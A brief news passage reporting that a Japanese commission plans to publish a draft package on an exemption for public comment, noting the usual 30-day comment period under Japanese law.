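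After consulting the groups, the Commission plans to publish a draft package for public comment, which would be the first open consultation on the details of the exemption. Japanese law normally allows at least 30 days for comments on new rules.
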